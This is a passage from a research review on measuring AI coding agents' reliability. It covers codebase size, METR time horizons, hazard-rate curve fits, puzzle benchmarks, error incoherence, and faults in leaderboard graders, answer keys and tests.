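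All seven projects in Li, Su and Lyu's study are public, so a model could have memorised the expected values. To prevent this, the researchers changed the names, constants and input data in each test and ran it to get the new answer. DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus answered 73.2% of the original questions correctly and 61.0% of the altered ones. Memory may explain only part of this drop, because the new inputs could also be harder. The projects were still public, so the comparison does not show how well agents would handle private code.

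### Larger changes

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what the program does. The reference solutions changed between 35 and 2,073 lines. Success fell for all models as the required change grew, then rose slightly for changes of more than 571 lines.

The rise makes sense because many of the largest tasks were mass renames. Renaming a class in 200 files changes many lines but takes only one decision, and a single command can make most of the changes. Adding dollars to the shop might change fewer lines, but the agent would have to decide how to handle each price. The number of changed lines is therefore only a rough measure of how much work a task involves.

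Like a long workflow, a larger change gives an agent more chances to miss something. Even the best model in SWE Atlas often missed places in the code that needed changing.

Strict grading adds to this effect. A refactoring had to pass the project's tests and meet a checklist of requirements, such as removing old code that the new version replaced. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks on the tests alone, but the best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 48.6% under the full standard. In one task from k6, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single method that returned a stored result when called again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the method but left the old procedure in place and repeated the work on every call, and it failed all three attempts.

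### Code the agent wrote itself

All these tests start from existing code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then extend it. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, 196 in total. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and its own code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add more programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections.

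None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of the stages. Core tests cover behaviour that the requirements state or show. Across all models, the pass rate on these tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a stage more than doubled.

The code also became harder to maintain. The share of each program's complexity that lay in functions that were already very complex rose in 77% of the runs. This share averaged 0.68 for agents, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source projects. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages.

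These results show that agents do worse as a project goes on, but they don't show that the size or quality of the code is the cause. Later stages require different features, which may be harder to build. Also, when an agent crashed partway through a problem, the researchers gave it zero for the remaining stages, which would lower the later scores even if those stages were no harder.

A further experiment casts doubt on messy code as the main cause of failures. The researchers told three models to avoid redundant and overcomplicated code. In GPT-5.5's code, the share of complexity in very complex functions fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model passed every test at only 9.2% of the stages, compared with 14.8% without the instruction. The instruction may have made the model worse at following the requirements, so messy code could still cause some failures. Researchers could measure its effect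 directly by giving agents the same final requirements with either their own code or a clean version of the same program.

### Records of real projects

Public records cover far more codebases than any experiment. On GitHub, an agent proposes a change through a pull request, which the project then merges (accepts) or closes. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) studied how long projects took to merge or close 25,841 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, across 392 repositories (projects' codebases).

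He divided the variation in waiting times into two parts. Let τ² be the variance between repositories and σ² the variance among requests in the same repository. The repository's share of the total is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where ICC stands for intraclass correlation. If one project resolved every request in about an hour and another took about a day, the ICC would be close to 1. If waiting times varied just as much within each project as across all of them, it would be close to 0. Russo found an ICC of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.52, after accounting for features such as the size of the change, the agent and the project's popularity. About two-fifths of the remaining variation therefore lay between repositories.

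Adding the size and age of the codebase to the statistical model reduced the variance between repositories by only 0.8%. The reduction was larger for rejections (9.2%) and for conflicts with other changes to the same code (11.5%), but most of the variance remained. Size was measured crudely, as the repository's disk usage about a year after the requests.

In 280 repositories with enough requests from both agents and humans, the variance in waiting times between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' requests as for humans'. This could be because projects differ in their unwritten rules for agents, in which agents they use, or in who starts the agents' work.

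Waiting time is weak evidence of whether the code is correct. In the wider dataset, projects merged more than half of the accepted agent requests within six minutes, often with no recorded review. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 agent requests that claimed to make software faster and reran 30 of the merged ones. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests did not cover.

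Acceptance of the agent's fixes depended more on the project's history with the agent than on the type of fix or the evidence for it. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% as the agent built up a record of accepted work in the repository. A project's merge rate may therefore reflect its maintainers' trust in an agent as much as the agent's reliability there.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined whether reviewers have to point out surrounding code more often in large projects, as would be expected if agents overlook more of it there. One reviewer, for example, told an agent to use an existing function in a file that the agent's request had not touched. A program found references of this kind in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' requests.

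The odds of such a reference were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 1.59. If 5% of comments in one project contained such a reference, about 6.6% would in a project ten times as large. Most of the increase was between small and mid-sized projects. Among projects with at least 1,500 code files, the estimate was close to no change but too imprecise to rule out a further increase.

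Comments on human requests showed almost the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 1.41, so the result is weak evidence of a problem specific to agents. Large projects contain more functions and conventions to mention, regardless of who writes the change. The program that checked the comments missed more than half of the references, and Farrag could not determine whether it missed a different proportion in large projects.

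Documentation might help agents find code they would otherwise overlook. Some projects keep a file of instructions for agents that describes the code's structure and conventions. Farrag found no clear evidence that these files changed the relationship between codebase size and reviewers' references, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

### Tasks that teams choose to give to agents

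These records can't show how an agent's success would change if its codebase grew, because teams choose which tasks to give it. Suppose an agent completes 90% of small fixes and 40% of new features, whatever the size of the codebase. A team with a large codebase is cautious and gives it four small fixes for every new feature, so it succeeds 80% of the time. A team with a small codebase gives it four new features for every small fix, so it succeeds 50% of the time. The agent appears to do better in large codebases, although size doesn't affect its success on either kind of task.

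Researchers can adjust for observable differences, such as the number of changed lines, but they usually can't see which tasks a team kept for its own developers or how many attempts an agent made before someone submitted the result. Projects also choose their agents. In Russo's data, 285 of the 392 repositories had requests from only one agent, which makes it hard to separate the agent's effect from the project's.

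*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the developers did not choose when they could use it. When AI was allowed, they usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

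The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools date from the first half of 2025 and current agents are far more capable.

The trial also did not measure the effect of codebase size. All the developers worked in mature projects, so the slowdown could have come from the size of the code, strict quality standards or the developers' expertise, which left AI less to add. To isolate size, researchers would need to repeat the trial in small projects with equally experienced developers. The trial measured developers' working time, which can rise even when the AI completes its part correctly.

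METR's February 2026 follow-up included newly recruited developers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, METR called the results for this group "very weak evidence" and warned that selection effects could have influenced them. Such effects can arise even when AI use is randomly assigned for each task. For example, developers who depend heavily on AI might decline to join a trial that could make them work without it, or leave out the tasks where they need it most.

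## Difficulty levels

Researchers need a measure of difficulty beyond codebase size to judge whether an agent should have solved a task it failed.

### Four ways to define difficulty

Suppose an online shop has three jobs for an agent: write 500 short product descriptions, add prices in dollars, and find out why one payment in ten thousand disappears. Someone could rank their difficulty by how long a skilled person would need, an expert's rating, the number of steps, or how often agents fail, and these rankings could easily differ.

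Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person is easy to understand and allows comparisons between very different kinds of work. But the time a person needs may not reflect how hard the task is for an agent. Writing a set of product descriptions might take a person days and an agent minutes. Conversely, Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that people could quickly solve some simple spatial problems that AI systems could not.

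Asking an expert to rate a task's difficulty takes less work than timing people on it, but the ratings are often wrong. In a research note, METR (2026) compared its estimates of task length with the times people actually took, and concluded that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task rated at four hours could therefore plausibly take anywhere from one hour to sixteen.

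Steps are easy to count in a puzzle, but in other tasks some steps are harder than others. Fixing the missing payment may take only one edit, after a long search for the cause. GAIA's difficulty levels have the same weakness because they are partly based on the number of steps.

Agents' failure rate is the most direct measure of difficulty, but explaining failures by difficulty is then circular, because "hard" just means that agents often fail. Luck alone can also make tasks look hard. If an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks and attempts each one four times, it will fail all four attempts on about six of them. Those six would look like the hardest, yet the agent would solve about half of them on a fifth attempt. Failure rates from one group of agents can help predict how another group will do, but they don't show what makes a task hard.

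### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon, introduced by Thomas Kwa and colleagues in March 2025, puts agents on a scale of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
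2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The version of the task suite that METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion time and used an expert's estimate.

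The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where p is the predicted success rate, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would solve 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallower curve puts it further below the 50% horizon.

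A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

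### Recent horizons and their uncertainty

In March 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the task suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated their lengths rather than timing people doing them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements with that suite were unreliable above 16 hours.

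In an update published on November 20, 2026, METR reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

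METR's research note examined how much the earlier estimates depended on the method. It focused on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the end of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use only private tasks (Opus 4.6) | Falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes | Falls for most recent models |
| Fit another reasonable curve (recent models) | Falls by up to 35% | Rises by up to 100% |
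| Correct for errors in task lengths (leading models) | Falls by perhaps 30%, with 0% to 60% possible | Rises by perhaps 20%, with 0% to 50% possible |

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. The published intervals already include that uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction. The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

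With a logistic fit, an agent's failures on trivial tasks can also raise its headline figure, the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

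Errors in estimating task length cause another bias. If METR overestimates some lengths and underestimates others, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high. This makes the time horizons of the best agents look too long.

METR calculates task lengths only from successful human attempts, so a task that most people failed may count as short if one person solved it quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is better established than any single horizon. However, the analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which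 could also affect the trend.

### How much tasks of equal length vary

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent always solves half of them, or that it has an even chance on each. METR tested GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of them.

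Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if task length and the choice of agent fully determined the chance of success, all of an agent's attempts at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. Across METR's task suite, they did 83% of the time. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a great deal in difficulty, and much of what looks like an agent's unreliability at a given length is variation in difficulty between tasks.

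Task length also predicts success better in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 systems, then compared it with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose with length over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the logistic curve did.

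### What messiness adds

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic grader. Real work is often messier, since people may have to coordinate with colleagues, work out an unclear goal or satisfy a reviewer. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Two tasks of equal length can therefore differ in difficulty, depending on how messy they are and how success is judged.

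The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The difference may be much larger in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

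These ratios reflect more than messiness. The long horizons are extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR on the same models. The horizons may also count different people's time. A job that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an employee two. If an agent has an even chance of completing it, that suggests an eight-hour horizon in METR's terms but a two-hour one for a company that counts its own staff's time.

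### The constant-hazard model

Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. He suggested that each agent's chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed yet, stays roughly constant, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. This chance is called the hazard, and the minutes are measured in human working time.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h. A task twice as long contains two such stretches, so the agent completes it with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For a task of any length t, this gives

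$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is t = h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014h. An agent that solves half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes.

Ord interpreted a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them fails the whole task. A constant hazard rate would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

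The model fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR revised the 50% and 80% horizons to about 55 and 20 minutes in March 2026. From the revised 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes.

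Ord noticed that people did not fit the constant-hazard model. They solved about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts a 0.4% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the correct value for six-hour tasks.)

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis for agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to the constant-hazard formula:

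$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. The estimates were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The choice of curve matters most for very high success rates, as these calculations for an agent with a ten-hour horizon show:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 20 hours | Success at 40 hours |
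|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 9 minutes | 3 hours 13 minutes | 25% | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 6 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 33% | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1 hour 31 minutes | 35% | 20% |

The logistic and Weibull curves are almost the same for long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord found a factor of 20 with the curves fitted to METR's data. Because the two fit the data about equally well, Ord considers the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who needs an agent to work almost every time.

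### Why a falling curve does not show a falling hazard

Even if an agent's success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts, the hazard within each task may still be constant. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the others 16 hours. Its overall success rate is about 50% on three-hour tasks and 39% on six-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 50% at three hours would give 25% at six. The agent has failed most of the harder tasks by three hours, so the rest of the curve mainly shows its results on the easier ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

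*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that if no limit is placed on how tasks differ in difficulty, a logistic curve with β below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not determine which of these occurs.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant, even when tasks vary in difficulty. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-hour run. The chance that both one-hour runs succeed (pass^2) therefore equals the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. In the Weibull version, with shape parameter k, the matching single run is 2^(1/k) times as long instead of twice as long. A factor below 2 indicates a rising hazard.

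Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), in which the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore have a horizon of about 50 minutes for four successes in a row. A constant hazard predicts a factor of four, but the measured factor corresponds to k of about 1.6, which would mean that the hazard rises.

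Zhao's analysis found no evidence of a falling hazard. The main version pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data and for nine of ten in the newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five and none of the ten.

All these estimates assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, for example because they involve more reading, agents will fail more often on them even if the hazard stays constant during a run. METR's data show only whether an agent completed the task, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish this from a rising hazard. To do so, they would need to give an agent the same opening steps in a short task and a long one, and check its work at the same point in each.

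### Puzzles of adjustable size

Puzzles allow this kind of control because researchers can change their size without changing the rules. In the best-known example, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested pairs of models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. They varied the number of disks, checkers, blocks or travellers in four puzzles.

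On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used less text. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model had zero accuracy, which the researchers described as a fundamental limitation.

However, the number of disks is a misleading measure of difficulty in the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles. Solving it with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 (4,095 moves). On a chart, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the chance of an error on each move stayed the same.

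*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply, argued that faults in the test had caused part of the collapse. The models had to write out every move, so the answer to a large puzzle could exceed their output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that generates the moves. It also notes that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but follows a simple repeating rule, while a puzzle with few moves may need a lot of searching.

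The objections weaken the claim of a fundamental limit, but writing out thousands of moves without a mistake still tests reliability. An agent that has to update thousands of records faces a similar problem unless it can write a program to make the updates. The study's models date from early 2025 or before, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models.

Later experiments looked at individual steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes one in which models were given the necessary knowledge and a plan, and only had to carry out the plan. Earlier errors made later errors more likely for models that did not reason before answering, but Qwen3's accuracy with reasoning switched on stayed relatively stable up to turn 100.

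Zhao tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. The task was a chain of simple arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

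Three repetitions with new chains gave similar results. In one of them, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, completed the first 48 steps 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps.

Longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause of the higher error rate, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short version. This suggests that splitting a long job into parts can make an agent more reliable, provided that something checks the result of each part before the next begins. The experiment covers only two small models and one artificial task without tools, but it shows that the assumption behind the hazard estimates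 can fail.

### Do errors become less consistent on longer tasks?

An agent can fail a task by making the same mistake every time or a different one on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting errors into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. For squared errors, the measure is

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

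Suppose the shop's correct total for the day is 100 euros and two agents are each always off by 10. The agent that always reports 90 has an incoherence of 0. The one that reports 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an incoherence of 1, because its average is correct.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, for all the tasks and leading models they tested. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and they conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to remove this incoherence.

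The result links incoherence to how long the models worked, not to how long the task was. A model that is unsure what to do may both reason for longer and give more varied answers, so the extra reasoning may not cause the incoherence. To test whether it does, researchers would have to lengthen the task or set the amount of reasoning themselves.

METR's data, in which agents often failed a task on every attempt, do not necessarily contradict this, because a pass-or-fail grade would not distinguish six different mistakes from one mistake repeated six times. The difference matters because comparing several answers can expose errors that vary, and averaging or voting may correct them. Comparison won't expose the error of an agent that always reports 90 euros, because its answers will all agree.

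### Uneven ability

A single difficulty scale is valid only if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every agent. But an agent can complete a task that takes an expert a day and fail one that takes the expert a minute. Opus 4.6, for example, failed some very short tasks, and leading models answered some of the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* incorrectly.

The order of difficulty can also differ between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Which model ranks as more capable therefore depends on the index's mix of mathematics and programming tasks, and no single ranking of the tasks by difficulty would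 fit both models well.

Models with similar scores on the index can also differ in practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on these tasks. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

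Time horizons vary even more between fields. METR estimated them for nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In some fields, AI could replace people only on tasks lasting seconds to minutes. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Within a field, the time a task takes people can also be a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between the two on video-understanding tasks.

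Combining such different abilities in one curve can produce a horizon that describes none of them. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours for data analysis and one hour for web design, and that success falls steeply with task length in both (β = 2). On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its overall 50% horizon would be four hours, but it would solve 94% of the four-hour data tasks and 6% of the four-hour design tasks. Its overall 80% horizon would be about 49 minutes, compared with eight hours for data analysis alone and 30 minutes for web design. A company that wanted help with only one kind of work would need the separate curves.

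## Faults in graders and scaffolds

An agent can do a task correctly and still score zero because the software that grades and stores attempts has faults. These faults make the agent look unreliable if they affect only some runs, and brittle if they affect only some versions of a task.

### From the last action to the recorded score

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to Friday. The agent changes the booking and tells the customer it is done. In a test like τ-bench, several things still have to go right before the correct score appears on a leaderboard:

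1. The conversation has to end in a way that starts the grader. If the scaffold closes it differently, the grader never runs, and the software may store the attempt as a failure.
2. The grader carries out a reference solution to find out what the database should look like. If that answer key has the wrong flight, a correct agent fails.
3. The grader compares the two databases or, on coding tasks, runs tests. Either check can reject a valid solution or accept a bad one.
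4. The software saves the score, the cost and a log of the agent's actions. It can count a cost twice or add actions the agent never took.
5. The benchmark's maintainers may later grade the saved attempt again with newer software, which can misread the old file.

If the agent moves the booking correctly every time but the grader runs on only half of its attempts, its recorded success rate is 50% and its pass^5 is about 3%. A reader could not tell from these scores alone that the agent succeeded every time.

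### A 13-point gap from missing grades

Something similar happened on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited HAL and the leaderboard of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, from their published records, without running any agents.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to the benchmark, and Generalist is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower, which suggested that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate than one built for the benchmark.

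τ-bench grades a conversation only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist sends one closing message and exits, usually before the customer has sent that signal. As a result, the grader checked 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of Generalist's, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing attempts under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling's. These are the results for six of the nine models:

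| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all attempts graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |

Each Generalist figure comes from 40 to 82 attempts, so small differences between the scaffolds for one model mean little. The tie also depends partly on a lenient rule. Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, because the right solution leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, its success rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but all 23 newly passing attempts contained the required change.

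HAL's logs also contained actions by the grader. To work out the correct result, the grader runs the reference solution in the same simulated system the agent used, and the system adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found these steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the log showed a complete correct solution. Using these logs to measure how similar an agent's runs are could overestimate its consistency, because the grader takes the same steps every time.

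HAL's cost figures had a separate fault. In 70 of 134 runs, it counted every model call twice, so it listed one run that cost $74.99 at $149.98. The total was correct in 46 runs.

### The same attempts under new software

τ²-bench lets users grade saved attempts again when the grading software changes. The agent's actions stay exactly the same, so any change in the score comes from the instrument.

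One update changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, with no warning that old and new scores were not comparable. Liu regraded 800 saved attempts with the new criteria, and 77 switched between pass and fail. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks. A correction to the banking tasks, which the maintainers did announce, still moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

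A much larger error affected the telecom tasks. Some recordings come from a "solo" mode, in which the agent also uses tools that normally belong to the customer. The software detected this mode by looking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the software rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Every recorded call to those tools failed, so the simulated system never received the changes the calls should have made.

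The scores for these four files fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The software printed warnings about individual calls but no error message, and reported the new scores as usual. A file from the agent whose name the software recognised kept its original score, which shows that the name check caused the drops.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults in their system and posted warnings within five weeks, but by November 3, 2026, they had not changed the published numbers. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such faults are. Liu expects more faults because other benchmarks also start the grader when a conversation ends and regrade old files with new software.

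### Wrong answer keys

Regrading an attempt does not help if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks out of their main results. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in those 24 tasks, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. To see how much the errors mattered, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the remaining 26.

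Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, also improved markedly, as would be expected, since a rightly confident agent looks overconfident when a faulty answer key marks its correct answer wrong.

Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. One possible reason is that a wrong answer key rejects the same correct answer every time, which can make an agent look less capable but more consistent than it is. An agent that fails all five runs of a task gets a perfect outcome consistency of 1 on that task. If a correct key passed four of those runs, the agent would score only 0.36.

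Some of the gain in accuracy could also have come from the remaining tasks being easier than the removed ones. To measure the effect of the errors alone, researchers would have to correct the 24 tasks and grade the same attempts again. Liu's comparison of scaffolds leaves out only nine of the 50 tasks, so it includes at least 15 of the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues considered flawed.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

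Coding benchmarks use tests to grade solutions. SWE-bench takes its tests from the original projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so the tests may miss mistakes in a different fix.

In one task, the agent had to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference fix converts the password to text first, because the function that starts the program accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed. An agent that included the conversion on only some runs would have looked perfectly reliable.

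In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps throughout SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for untested code around each fix. The model also wrote plausible but faulty repairs, and the researchers added tests to catch any that still passed.

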